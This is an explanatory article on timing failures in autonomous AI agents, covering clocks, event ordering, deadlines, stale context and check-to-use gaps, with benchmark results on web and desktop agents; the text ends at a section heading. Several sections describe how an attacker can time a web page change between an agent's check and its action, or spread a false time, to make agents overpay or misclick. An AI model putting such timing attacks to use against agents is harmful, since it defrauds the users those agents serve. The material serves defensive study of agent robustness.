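# Timing, clock integrity and time-related failures in autonomous AI agents

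## Time in an agent's loop: clocks, order and deadlines

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The agent observes some part of the world, chooses an action, carries it out through other software and observes again. People use agents to write code, fill in web forms, make purchases and steer robots. Each pass takes time, and the world keeps changing meanwhile. Prices move, colleagues edit files and login sessions expire. A timing failure occurs when an agent's information is out of date, its clock is wrong, or it acts too slowly or too quickly for the situation. Engineers met most of these failures in databases, computer networks and control systems long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

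In this example, a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket for next Friday for at most €80 and to send the confirmation by 6 p.m. The agent searches a booking site and finds a seat at €74. The model spends forty seconds comparing trains, then requests the purchase. The site charges the card and issues the ticket. The times below are invented, but the sequence is typical.

| Time | What happens | What can go wrong |
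|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent works out which date "next Friday" is | The machine's clock is wrong, or the model assumes the wrong year |
| 14:00:05 | The site returns a fare of €74 | The page is an old copy and the fare has already changed |
| 14:00:06 | Searches on two other sites are still running | The choice of train depends on which result arrives first |
| 14:00:06 to 14:00:46 | The model computes | The fare rises to €95, or a second agent working for the same family buys the same trip |
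| 14:00:46 | The agent submits the purchase | The site's hold on the seat has run out |
| 14:00:47 onwards | The agent waits for an answer | The answer is slow, the agent tries again and the user owns two tickets |
| 17:30 | After a cancelled train and hundreds of further steps, the agent is still rebooking | The €80 limit no longer has any effect on what the agent does |

The forty seconds between seeing the fare and paying it are the check-to-use gap, which security engineers call TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). If the fare changes in that gap, the €74 the agent still relies on is stale state. The two agents buying the same trip are in a race condition, because the result depends on their relative timing and nothing enforces an order. The forgotten price limit is behavioural drift, a gradual departure from instructions over a long task.

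### What the model has in front of it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines its instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, a request that other software do something or return information. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the user sees a reply.

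The model chooses its next action based on its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (small units of text or image data) present when the model generates its output. A fare in the context is therefore text that stays the same when the site changes the price. Codex begins each new prompt with the old one, unchanged, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. When the working directory changes mid-conversation, the software adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. If an agent built this way checked a fare twice, it would have both €74 and €95 in its context and would have to work out which was current. On very long tasks, when the context nears its maximum length, the software replaces it with a summary, which can omit the price limit.

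Most agents learn in synchronous environments, which pause until the agent acts. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared these with real-time environments, which advance at a fixed interval even if the agent is still reasoning. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to play the arcade games Frogger and Snake, and measured the interval by how many tokens the model could generate before the game advanced. When the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the version trained in a synchronous environment lost at least 97% of its reward. Another version, which trained under gradually increasing time pressure and received new observations while reasoning, lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on an unfamiliar one. Two arcade games and one small model are thin evidence about how often large agents make timing errors, but the experiment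 does show that skills learned in a synchronous environment can fail to carry over to a real-time one.

Some of the delay is unavoidable. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, states that if computing an action takes time δ, an action at time t cannot depend on anything observed after t − δ. In the ticket example δ is forty seconds, though a designer can shorten it by feeding in new information while the model reasons. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports agents that did this without extra training. They received a correction partway through a mathematics or image problem and revised their reasoning, with less success the later the correction came. The method depends on somebody sending the correction, and booking sites rarely alert shoppers when a fare goes up.

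### Wall clocks and monotonic clocks

A wall clock gives the date and the time of day, and people or programs can set it forwards or backwards. A monotonic clock never runs backwards, and programs use it to measure elapsed time. In *Proposal*, a design document for the programming language Go, Cox (2017) explained why a computer needs both, using the example of a wristwatch that is 44 seconds fast. If the owner corrects the watch while timing a 60-second event, the event appears to take 16 seconds, and a ten-second event would appear to take minus 34 seconds.

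The same mistake can stall a program. Go originally timed its pauses by the wall clock, so a one-minute pause that began just before the clock went back an hour would have lasted 61 minutes. An agent waiting for a payment to go through could hang too. Such faults are hard to notice because the program works until somebody resets the clock. They can also make every copy of a program fail at once, backups included, because many computers handle a leap second, the extra second that timekeepers occasionally insert, by setting the clock back. Cox traced an outage at the internet company CloudFlare to a Go program that had measured a negative duration during a leap second.

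On Linux, the standard monotonic clock stops while the machine is suspended, according to Arch Linux's manual page *clock_getres(2)*. The page's sample output shows 14 hours 33 minutes on that clock and 20 hours 11 minutes on a variant that includes suspension, so the machine had been suspended for more than five and a half hours. Suppose an agent on a laptop has a ten-minute hold on a seat when the laptop's owner closes it over lunch. When the laptop wakes, the agent could calculate from a correctly working monotonic clock that the hold has eight minutes left, although it has already expired.

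An agent also can't use a monotonic clock to work out which date Friday falls on. It needs a wall clock with integrity, meaning that the clock's reading is close enough to true time and nobody has tampered with it. Cox's watch gained about five seconds a day, a gradual error called clock drift. Computers usually correct drift by comparing their clocks with a reference clock over a network.

### Order without a shared clock

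Buying the ticket involves at least three machines: the agent's, the booking site's and the bank's. Suppose the bank's clock is ten minutes slow. The agent sends its request at 14:00:46, and the bank approves the payment two seconds later but stamps the approval 13:50:48. If someone sorts the combined records by time, the approval will appear to come before the request.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events on different machines without relying on their physical clocks. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, if both occurred on the same machine and a came first, or if a was the sending of a message and b was its receipt. Also, if a → b and b → c, then a → c. If neither of two events happened before the other, they are concurrent, regardless of the times their clocks showed.

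A logical clock turns this relation into numbers. It is a counter that records the order of events without measuring time. Each machine raises its counter between one event and the next, and every message carries the sender's count. On receiving a message, a machine moves its counter past both its own value and the one in the message. With all three counters starting at zero and rising by one, the purchase runs like this:

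- The agent sends the purchase request at count 1, and the site receives it at 2.
- The site asks the bank for payment at 3, and the bank receives that at 4.
- The bank sends its approval to the agent at 5, and the agent receives it at 6.

The approval now correctly falls after the request, and the bank's slow clock doesn't affect the result. The method works without synchronized clocks because a message can't arrive before it is sent.

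The agent might also look at the user's calendar while it waits, at count 2. The bank's approval has count 5, but no chain of messages connects the two events, and neither could have affected the other. Under Lamport's "Clock Condition", if a → b, then C(a) < C(b), where C is the count. The converse does not hold, so a lower count does not prove that an event came first. In a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport traced the insight to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about the order of two events unless one could have caused the other.

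Lamport's 1978 paper opens with an airline that grants any request made before the flight is full. If a request and the sale of the last seat are concurrent, the messages between the machines are not enough to establish which came first, so the system needs a rule. Lamport's rule orders events by count and breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the machines. This gives every machine the same queue, though part of the order is arbitrary.

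Software for testing agents already uses counters of this kind. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooting games, the game advances at a fixed interval without waiting for the agents and gives each new observation a higher version number. The software around each agent stores the number of the last observation the model reasoned from, so it can detect a newer one by comparing two integers.

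However, a counter cannot show that forty seconds have passed or that a hold on a seat has expired. Lamport observed that failure has meaning only in physical time. If a bank's server doesn't reply, the silence alone doesn't show whether it has crashed or is just slow, so someone has to decide how long to wait before treating it as failed.

### Deadlines, and why speed is not enough

That decision creates a deadline. *Real Time Concepts and Terms* calls a deadline soft if a late result may still be useful, and hard if a late result has little or no value and may even lead to disaster. The user's six o'clock deadline is soft, since a confirmation at ten past is a small annoyance. The end of the site's hold is a hard deadline, because a payment that arrives afterwards buys nothing. The slides also include a more practical test, credited to Baker, by which a deadline is hard if people would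 pay to avoid missing it.

To avoid missing deadlines, an agent needs consistent timing as well as speed. If the hold lasts 30 seconds, an agent that always takes 20 seconds never loses a seat. An agent that takes 5 seconds in nineteen runs out of twenty and three minutes in the twentieth loses one seat in twenty, even though its average time is lower, at just under 14 seconds.

*Real-time systems* (Vardanega, 2010) quotes the computer scientist John Stankovic: "Real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing". Testing may not catch a timing failure, because the conditions that cause it may be rare. Before the first flight of the space shuttle in April 1981, there was a 1-in-67 chance of a temporary overload while the computers were starting up. Testers had not caught the problem, and the overload occurred on the day of the planned launch.

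Stankovic, Son and Hansson correct the same misconception among database users. They explain that the data a program combines must come from about the same moment, which speed alone does not ensure. A program controlling a chemical process will compute a meaningless result if it pairs a current temperature with an old pressure. An agent will do the same if it pairs a fare from 14:00 with a seat count from 13:40, even if both were accurate when it read them.

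### Accident and attack

If a fare changes at random moments, once an hour on average, the chance of a change during any given forty seconds is about 1.1%. That figure doesn't apply when someone who controls the page can tell that an agent has just read it and deliberately changes it then, because the odds now depend on what that person can see and do. A time-based attack is one that works through a clock, a delay, the order of events or the moment of activation. A threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what must be protected, has to cover the attacker's control over timing separately from the rate of accidental changes.

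Some precautions help against both. Rereading the fare immediately before paying, a form of pre-execution validation, leaves less time for either kind of change. Other precautions are less effective against attacks. Routine correction keeps a drifting clock accurate, but it can spread a false time if an attacker controls the source. Timing attacks are older than language models. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, place them among the classical threats to computer-controlled machinery, alongside attacks on sensors, controllers and motors.

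### What is different about agents

A conventional booking program faces every hazard in the table, but usually on a much smaller scale, because it compares the fare with the limit and submits the order within milliseconds. Cutting the gap in the ticket example from forty seconds to forty milliseconds lowers the chance of an accidental fare change from 1.1% to about 1 in 90,000. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems of several agents, stresses that a model's computation lasts seconds to minutes, while the tool call that follows finishes in milliseconds. The length of an agent's computation also varies from run to run, so a designer cannot simply allow a fixed time for it.

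The programmer of a conventional system also knows in advance which step checks the fare and which step pays, and can lock the record from the check until the payment. An agent chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the last one. Anthropic describes agents that keep file paths and web links and load the data only when the task requires it. Nobody can therefore know in advance which observation a purchase will depend on, and the agent may have made that observation two hundred tool calls earlier.

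A database that detects a conflict can cancel the half-finished work and start over, but an agent may already have done something it can't undo, such as sending an email, buying a non-refundable ticket or moving a robot's arm. Ma and colleagues argue that in the physical world even a check just before acting is not enough, because the same movement can be safe in one state and harmful in another that the sensors can't distinguish from it. This is less of a problem for a train ticket, where the relevant state is mostly a price and a free seat. The site can check both when it takes payment, provided the agent's order includes the €80 limit and the site enforces it.

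## Acting on information that has gone out of date

A booking site can refuse an order that breaks the user's price limit, but many of an agent's actions have no such safeguard. Suppose the user asks at 14:30 which platform a train leaves from, and the agent answers from a page it loaded at 14:00. If the platform has changed since then, the user may go to the wrong one, because nothing checks the answer unless the agent reloads the page first.

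### Stale, false and forgotten

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition of stale information. Let o be an observation that an agent made by reading a source R, such as a file or a web page. The observation is stale at step j if it is still in the agent's context and reading R again would now return something different:

stale(o, j) ⇔ o ∈ C_j and o ≠ read_j(R)

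Here C_j is the context at step j. The first condition distinguishes staleness from forgetting. If the software summarizes a long conversation and leaves out the €74 fare, the agent has no old fare to rely on. The second condition distinguishes staleness from a false belief, which was never true. Looking again fixes staleness, and it also helps an agent that has forgotten something it can still look up. But if the site listed the wrong platform from the start, the agent will find the same wrong platform when it looks again.

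A model can also have the new value in its context and still use the old one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this "stale binding" in *When Context Changes*. When open-source models answered with the old value, they could still recover the updated value from the models' internal activity. Checking the value again would only add a second copy of information that the model already had and failed to select.

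*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses "stale" more loosely, for any observation older than a set number of turns, whether or not anything has changed. This rule is meant to save space in the context and doesn't show whether a fare is still correct.

### Validity intervals and expiry times

An agent can't apply the exact definition directly, because it would have to reread the source to find out whether it needed to reread the source. Engineers who build real-time databases, which hold sensor readings for factories and similar systems, use the age of the data as a substitute. Ramamritham, in *Real-Time Databases*, stores each item as a value, a timestamp and a validity interval, the length of time for which the value counts as valid. An item is fresh as long as

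current time − timestamp ≤ validity interval.

With a validity interval of 60 seconds, a fare read at 14:00:05 is fresh until 14:01:05. A second interval limits how far apart the timestamps of combined items may be, so a program can detect when a current temperature is paired with an old pressure, as in the earlier example. Ramamritham also suggests dating anything computed from several readings by the oldest of them. If an agent calculates a trip's cost at 14:20 from a fare read at 14:19 and a hotel price read at 13:40, the total dates from 13:40.

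The expiry time on cached data works in much the same way. A cache stores copies of data so that software doesn't have to fetch the originals each time. Each copy has a "time to live", after which the software fetches a new one. Neither method detects a change. The fare might rise a second after the agent reads it, or stay the same for a week after the copy expires. An expiry time is exact only when the owner of the data guarantees it, as the booking site does when it holds a seat for ten minutes.

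Validity intervals also cause trouble when computation is slow. *Limitations of Validity Intervals in Data Freshness Management* (Kang, 2024) points out that the interval must be at least as long as the time needed to retrieve and analyse the data. Otherwise the data expire before the analysis ends, and a program that requires fresh data has to start over, possibly forever. Older control systems met this condition without anyone checking, because they only compared a sensor reading with a threshold. An agent that computes for 40 seconds cannot meet a 30-second interval, however often it reloads the page.

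Kang proposes letting a program finish with the version of the data that was fresh when the program read it. That suits an analysis of traffic data, but an agent that bought tickets this way might submit orders at fares that no longer exist.

### How quickly information ages

Somebody still has to choose the length of the interval, and it should depend on how often the information changes. The earlier figure of 1.1% for forty seconds came from a fare that changes at random, once an hour on average. The chance of a change in any one second is then about 1 in 3,600, and the chance that the fare gets through t seconds unchanged is (1 − 1/3600)^t. This is almost exactly

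P(unchanged after time t) = e^(−rate × t).

After 6.5 seconds the chance is about 99.8%, and after 30 minutes it is 61%. After three hours it is 5%.

The same formula gives a validity interval for any level of risk. The interval is 36 seconds if the user accepts a 1% chance that the fare has changed, and about three minutes if the user accepts a 5% chance. The risk grows when an action depends on several values. If a trip involves ten prices that each change independently once an hour, the chance that all ten are unchanged after forty seconds is 89%, compared with 98.9% for one.

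The model assumes that the average rate of change is constant, that changes are independent of one another, and that their timing is unrelated to when the agent reads the page. These assumptions often fail for real information. Colleagues move meetings during working hours, and stations change platforms shortly before departure. The last assumption fails completely if an attacker can choose when the information changes.

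The formula also requires a rate of change, which an agent cannot measure if it has seen a page only once. It has to rely on general knowledge, for example that share prices change within seconds and baggage rules might stay the same for months.

### Temporal blindness

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models use such knowledge. It defines temporal blindness as failing to account for the real time that passes between messages. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios in which an agent has already used a tool to look something up or carry out a task. The user then asks a final question, which the agent can answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again. In one type of conversation, the agent has booked a flight and the user later asks whether the booking went through.

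The researchers had GPT-4o write the conversations from hand-written examples. After GPT-4.1 and human readers had removed the poor ones, 1,864 remained. Each appears three times, with a different amount of time before the last question:

| How quickly the information changes | Scenarios | Example | Average time before the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 29 | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes, 3 days or 3 months |
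| Moderately | 25 | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes, 3 hours or 3 days |
| Quickly | 22 | Stock market orders | 3 seconds, 3 minutes or 3 hours |

That made 5,592 cases. At least five people judged whether the agent in each case should answer directly or call a tool, and they could also say they were unsure but leaned one way. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. People wanted the agent to call a tool in 1,112 of them and to answer directly in 1,904.

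A model that never looked again would agree with people in 63% of these cases, simply because direct answers are more common. The researchers therefore used a balanced measure, the normalized alignment rate:

NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP counts the cases where people wanted the model to check again and it tried to, and FN those where they wanted it to and it didn't. TN counts the cases where people preferred a direct answer and the model gave one, and FP those where they preferred a direct answer but it called a tool. A model that always checks again, never checks again, or guesses scores 50%.

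Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored close to 50% and the best scored just over 55%, unsurprisingly, since they had no direct information about how much time had passed. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted them to check again.

Trouble subtracting timestamps doesn't explain this. When the researchers added the elapsed time in words, such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few improved by one to four percentage points.

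The models seemed to judge elapsed time by the number of turns in a conversation. They called tools more often in conversations with more turns, with or without timestamps, even when elapsed times were similar. An agent that does this would recheck a baggage rule after fifteen quick messages but rely on a three-hour-old share price after only two messages.

The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models supports the same conclusion. Only 1% to 3% of the reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp, and 9% to 16% contained any word about time. Some of the smaller models also failed to follow their own reasoning. In a quarter of all cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter version concluded that it should answer directly and then called a tool anyway. These cases made up 61% of its needless calls.

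Cheng and colleagues tried both prompting and further training. A general reminder in the prompt to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules about when to look again clearly helped reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the others. Further training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor responses people preferred over ones they rejected, and gave clear-cut cases more weight. All five small open models they trained improved greatly on 26 scenarios outside the training data. But the tests used the same conversation generator and the same kind of judges as the training, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to real use.

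TicToc measures agreement with people's expectations. No share price moved in the experiment, so the scores don't show how often a model would have given a wrong answer. TicToc also dropped the 46% of cases where people were unsure, so the models' poor scores come from questions most people found easy.

Message timestamps also leave out the time a model spends generating its answer. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which tested GPT-5 among other models, notes that a model can be given the current time but has no access to how long it has been generating. If an agent read the fare at 14:00:05 and has been computing for forty seconds since, it has no timestamp for the present moment unless the surrounding software supplies one.

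### Elapsed time as a hidden input

*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) instead supplied the elapsed time without adding text to the prompt. It converted the number of seconds into 31 numbers and fed these into the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The prompt described the situation, including any time limit, and the model chose one of four actions. For example, the right action was to reuse a cached copy if it was younger than its time to live and to refresh it otherwise. Other questions concerned background jobs, deadlines, usage quotas and idle sessions.

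After training, the model chose correctly 93% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers set the hidden time to zero and to 33% when they swapped in the time from another question. In the swapped cases, it usually chose the action that was right for the false time, so it was using the hidden time.

A model trained to use an ordinary timestamp in the prompt did even better, scoring 99%. Without that training, the same model scored 37% with or without a timestamp, which fits the TicToc result that supplying the time is not enough.

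This is a much narrower test than TicToc. The ChronoState prompt contains the time limit, so the model only has to compare two numbers, whereas a model in TicToc has to judge how long a hotel price is likely to last. Even the skill of comparing the numbers did not fully generalize to new kinds of question. Accuracy was 51% on questions about quotas alone, which had appeared in training only alongside other limits.

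Siavoshian and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code is more transparent and reliable for simple expiry checks. A program that compares an age with a limit answers every ChronoState question correctly. The hidden input keeps the time separate from text that users or web pages can alter, but the test with swapped times shows that the model will follow a wrong clock as readily as a correct one.

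### Newer models

The 18 models in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier. No published study has repeated the test on models from late 2026, but several experiments come close.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) changed a value in a simulated workplace after the agent had seen it. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the clinic moved the session to another location without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 got none of 16 bookings right. With a reminder to check and a link to the original record, it got two right, and it followed the link only once. When the confirmation page showed the new location, it got 15 right.

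In the insurance task, the policy limit changed before the claim was approved. Opus 5 looked up the policy again and approved the right amount in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in one of ten cases, and in nine when the approval page displayed the current policy. Displaying the policy raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct approvals from none to five. The wording of the tasks may explain part of the difference between Opus 5's insurance and clinic results, since the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions had no equivalent. Each figure comes from 10 to 16 cases with one run per case, so only the largest differences mean much. The clinic result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the Sonnet 5 result did not.

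A model can also know that time has passed but fail to act on that knowledge. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users return to a conversation weeks after the planned date of an event. In one case, the user had booked a medical check-up for 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand, and came back on 5 June to ask how to spend the evening. The four models that displayed their reasoning almost always checked the clock when the prompt didn't include the date.

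The researchers examined 346 answers in which these models had the current date. In 342 of them, the reasoning mentioned that the event was over, but in 116 the model still advised the user as though it were to come. Nearly all of these 116 came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. The later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the mistake in 84 answers, so the mistake is not inevitable in current models.

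Liu and colleagues' definition would not count the check-up note as stale, because the record still gives 6 May and reading it again returns the same text. The conclusion that the check-up is still to come has expired only because time has passed. Software that checks for edits would miss this kind of failure.

When the researchers added a note stating that the date had passed, the error fell from 73 of 123 matched answers to none. Stating the elapsed time barely helped in TicToc, because a model told that "2 minutes passed" still had to infer whether two minutes mattered. The note about the date removed the need for that inference. However, more than half of the answers that followed the note used words suggesting that the event had taken place, although the user might have missed or moved it. That count probably overstates the problem, because it comes from a word search that also picked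 up cautious phrasing.

### What it costs to look again

An agent could avoid most stale information by rereading everything before every action, but this would be slow and expensive. TicToc counts needless tool calls as errors for this reason, and Cheng and colleagues give the example of looking up the radius of the Earth twice.

As a simple rule, an agent should check a value again when the expected loss from acting on the old one exceeds the cost of checking. The expected loss is the chance that the value has changed multiplied by the loss if it has. If a fare change during the agent's forty seconds would cost the user €21, the expected loss is about 23 cents, so a check is worth making if it costs less than that. For a hospital monitor, the loss is so large that almost any check is worthwhile.

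Checks also use up time that the agent needs for the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini a fixed number of steps in simulated environments that kept changing. Each step could either advance the task or check one stored fact. Their method ranked the facts by importance to the task, relevance to the next action, time since the last check and the model's own uncertainty. In an environment of interdependent tools, 43% of the agent's stored facts were correct at the end with this method, compared with 31% when it checked at regular intervals.

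Time since the last check was the least useful of the three signals that improved accuracy. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, compared with 16 for leaving out importance. Leaving out the model's uncertainty raised the accuracy of the agent's knowledge of the world to 49%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. These results come from one older model in small artificial environments, and the exact figures would probably differ for a stronger model.

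An agent doesn't have to guess whether its information is current when software can detect changes. Concord, a system built by Liu and colleagues, records which file each observation came from and watches for edits. After a small edit, it corrects the old text in the agent's context. After a large one, it removes the text and makes the agent read the file again. They tested Concord on 40 questions about a set of documents. The agent first read a document containing a false detail, and the researchers then restored the correct version.

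| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5, correct of 40 | GLM 5.2, correct of 40 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct of 40 | Tokens used by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 | 590,000 |
| A warning that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 610,000 |
| A required comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 | 1,079,000 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 503,000 |

All three models answered every question correctly when no document changed, so the errors in the first row come from stale information. A warning helped only if the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after a warning, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. The required comparison worked better than the warning but nearly doubled Sonnet 5's cost, while Concord cost less than running without help.

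The test was easy for Concord because every change went through an editing tool that the system monitored. An agent gets no such signal when a website changes its fares, so it would have to check the page at intervals, with the same trade-off as before between the effort of checking and the risk of acting on an old fare. Concord also corrects only observations, so if the agent has already written a plan based on the €74 fare, that plan stays in the context with the old figure.

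## Changes between checking and acting

Even an agent that rereads every fact before every decision can act on outdated information, because a fact can change while the model is generating its decision. TicToc dealt with facts that go out of date between messages, whereas these changes happen within a single step of the agent's loop, in the check-to-use gap.

### From file names to web pages

Security researchers knew this gap as a weakness of file systems long before agents existed. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) described flaws in which "the binding of a name to an object changes between repeated references". Suppose a program with administrator rights checks that a user may change the file report.txt, and then opens report.txt to write to it. The operating system looks up the name each time, so if somebody makes it point to another file in between,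 the program writes to a file it never checked. Bishop and Dilger developed a method of searching UNIX programs for such flaws and used it to find a previously unknown one.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, adapted the idea to agents that operate a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

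s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A change to a web page between checking and acting matters if it makes the same action refer to a different target or value. Web pages change all the time, and most changes don't do this. A new headline at the bottom of a booking page doesn't affect what "click Buy" does. If an advertisement slides over the button, the click opens the advertisement. If the fare rises from €74 to €95, the click reaches the right button but buys the ticket at the wrong price.

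An attacker isn't needed for a page to change between an agent's check and its action. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load after an agent has picked its target and cover part of it, so the click lands on the advertisement.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured how often the screen changes between an agent's screenshot and its action in ordinary use. They ran an agent on 100 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of desktop work such as editing documents and managing files. The screen changed noticeably in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular spot.

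Developers rarely hear about these failures. Li, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, classified 158 bugs in 34 agents that work with images or sound, and traced only one to this kind of timing fault. The true number may well be higher, since a misplaced click looks much like an ordinary model error.

### Random changes and chosen moments

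A low rate of accidental change does not protect against someone who deliberately times a change to fall between the check and the action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on the same database. Their scripted agents carried out sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access, while other programs changed the same records. One safeguard reread the record, checked that the operation was still allowed, and then made the change in a separate command.

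In the first experiment, the other programs made their changes at random times. Under one heavy load, 66% of operations were unsafe without any check. With the second look, no more than 0.2% were unsafe under any load tested. A later experiment forced a change into the fraction of a millisecond between the second look and the write. This made 45.5% of operations unsafe, the same share as with no check. Five of the eleven test conditions contained a dangerous change, so every dangerous change got through.

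The second check worked in the first experiment because it left little time for an accidental change before the agent acted. The risk from a forced change doesn't depend on the average rate of change. A seller could change the fare only once an hour, as in the earlier example, and still catch an agent every time by waiting until one is deciding.

Real attackers fall between the two experiments, depending on how well they can predict when the agent will act. When the gap is several seconds long, their timing doesn't have to be very precise.

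### Counting plans that could go wrong

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how many agent tasks are open to this failure. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls their paper the first dedicated study of the problem in agents generally. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated set of banking, travel, messaging and office tools, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve hidden instructions. From each task's reference sequence of tool calls, they judged whether a later call depended on something an earlier call had read still being true. They labelled 56 of the 66 as potentially vulnerable.

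The resulting benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 56 tasks in which a change between the agent's check and its action would have mattered. It measures only exposure to such changes, because nobody made one, for example by moving a meeting or emptying an account, while the agent was working. Almost any task that involves looking something up and then acting on it will qualify.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences on an agent running on GPT-4o. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and rely on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the original requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice.

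The second was a detector. GPT-4o labelled every ordered pair of tools as risky or safe from their descriptions, and a monitor then looked for risky pairs in the agent's plans. It found 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent's planner produced. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. A tool's description doesn't show whether one call depends on another in a particular task, whereas the human labellers could also see the user's request.

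The third defence, fused tool calls, combined a risky pair of calls into one, so that the model no longer had to interpret the first result before requesting the second. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, though another program could still make a change in that time. Fusing also removes the model's chance to react to what the first call returns. A fused "read the fare and buy" would pay €95 unless the call itself included the €80 limit, so the method suits decisions that someone can write down in advance.

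The paper's headline result is that the three defences together reduced vulnerable executed sequences from 12% to 8%. This is hard to reconcile with its count of 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, which is 83%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the headline figures may include only the sequences that the detector flagged. The detector finds 14% of 56 vulnerable tasks, or about eight, which is 12% of 66. The reported reduction would then be from eight flagged sequences to five, using a detector that misses about six vulnerable sequences in seven. By the hand labels, rewriting the requests lowered the share of vulnerable plans from 83% to 80%. The evidence for a shorter gap between checking and acting is more solid than the evidence for the headline result.

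### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues changed web pages while agents were planning. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine purpose-built pages and five real sites (eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets). They tested ten popular open-source agents on three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example | Assumption that fails | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
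| Layout | A rotating banner moves on, and another advertisement takes the same spot | The target is still in the same place | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | The value is still the same | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | The step is still valid | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all fourteen cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed every layout case and failed all the others.

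Those three agents act on page elements through identifiers in the page's code. An agent that works this way still reaches a button after it has moved, and if the button has disappeared, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates hits whatever is at that point when the click arrives. How an agent acts seems to matter more here than how it observes the page. Midscene, another of the ten, can read the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

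Naming the element doesn't help when data changes or something expires, because the element is still the right one. The Buy button is the same at $500 and $700, but the agent based its decision on the price next to the button, and the instruction to click doesn't refer to that price. Similarly, when a password expires, the box and the submit button are still there, but the site no longer accepts the password.

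Because the built pages changed on a fixed schedule, these results show what happens when a change falls between checking and acting, but not how often that occurs. Two of the real-site cases are also very strict. They required the agent to report the current price of Apple shares and of Bitcoin from pages that update every few seconds, and counted an outdated answer as a failure. One reasoning step typically takes five to fifteen seconds, so an agent could hardly pass, and a person reading the price aloud might fail too. The ticket case is more convincing because the agent spends the user's money against an explicit instruction. Expiry is the least dangerous of the three, since the site refuses the expired code. The main risk is that the agent keeps trying with one expired code after another.

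### The gap on a desktop

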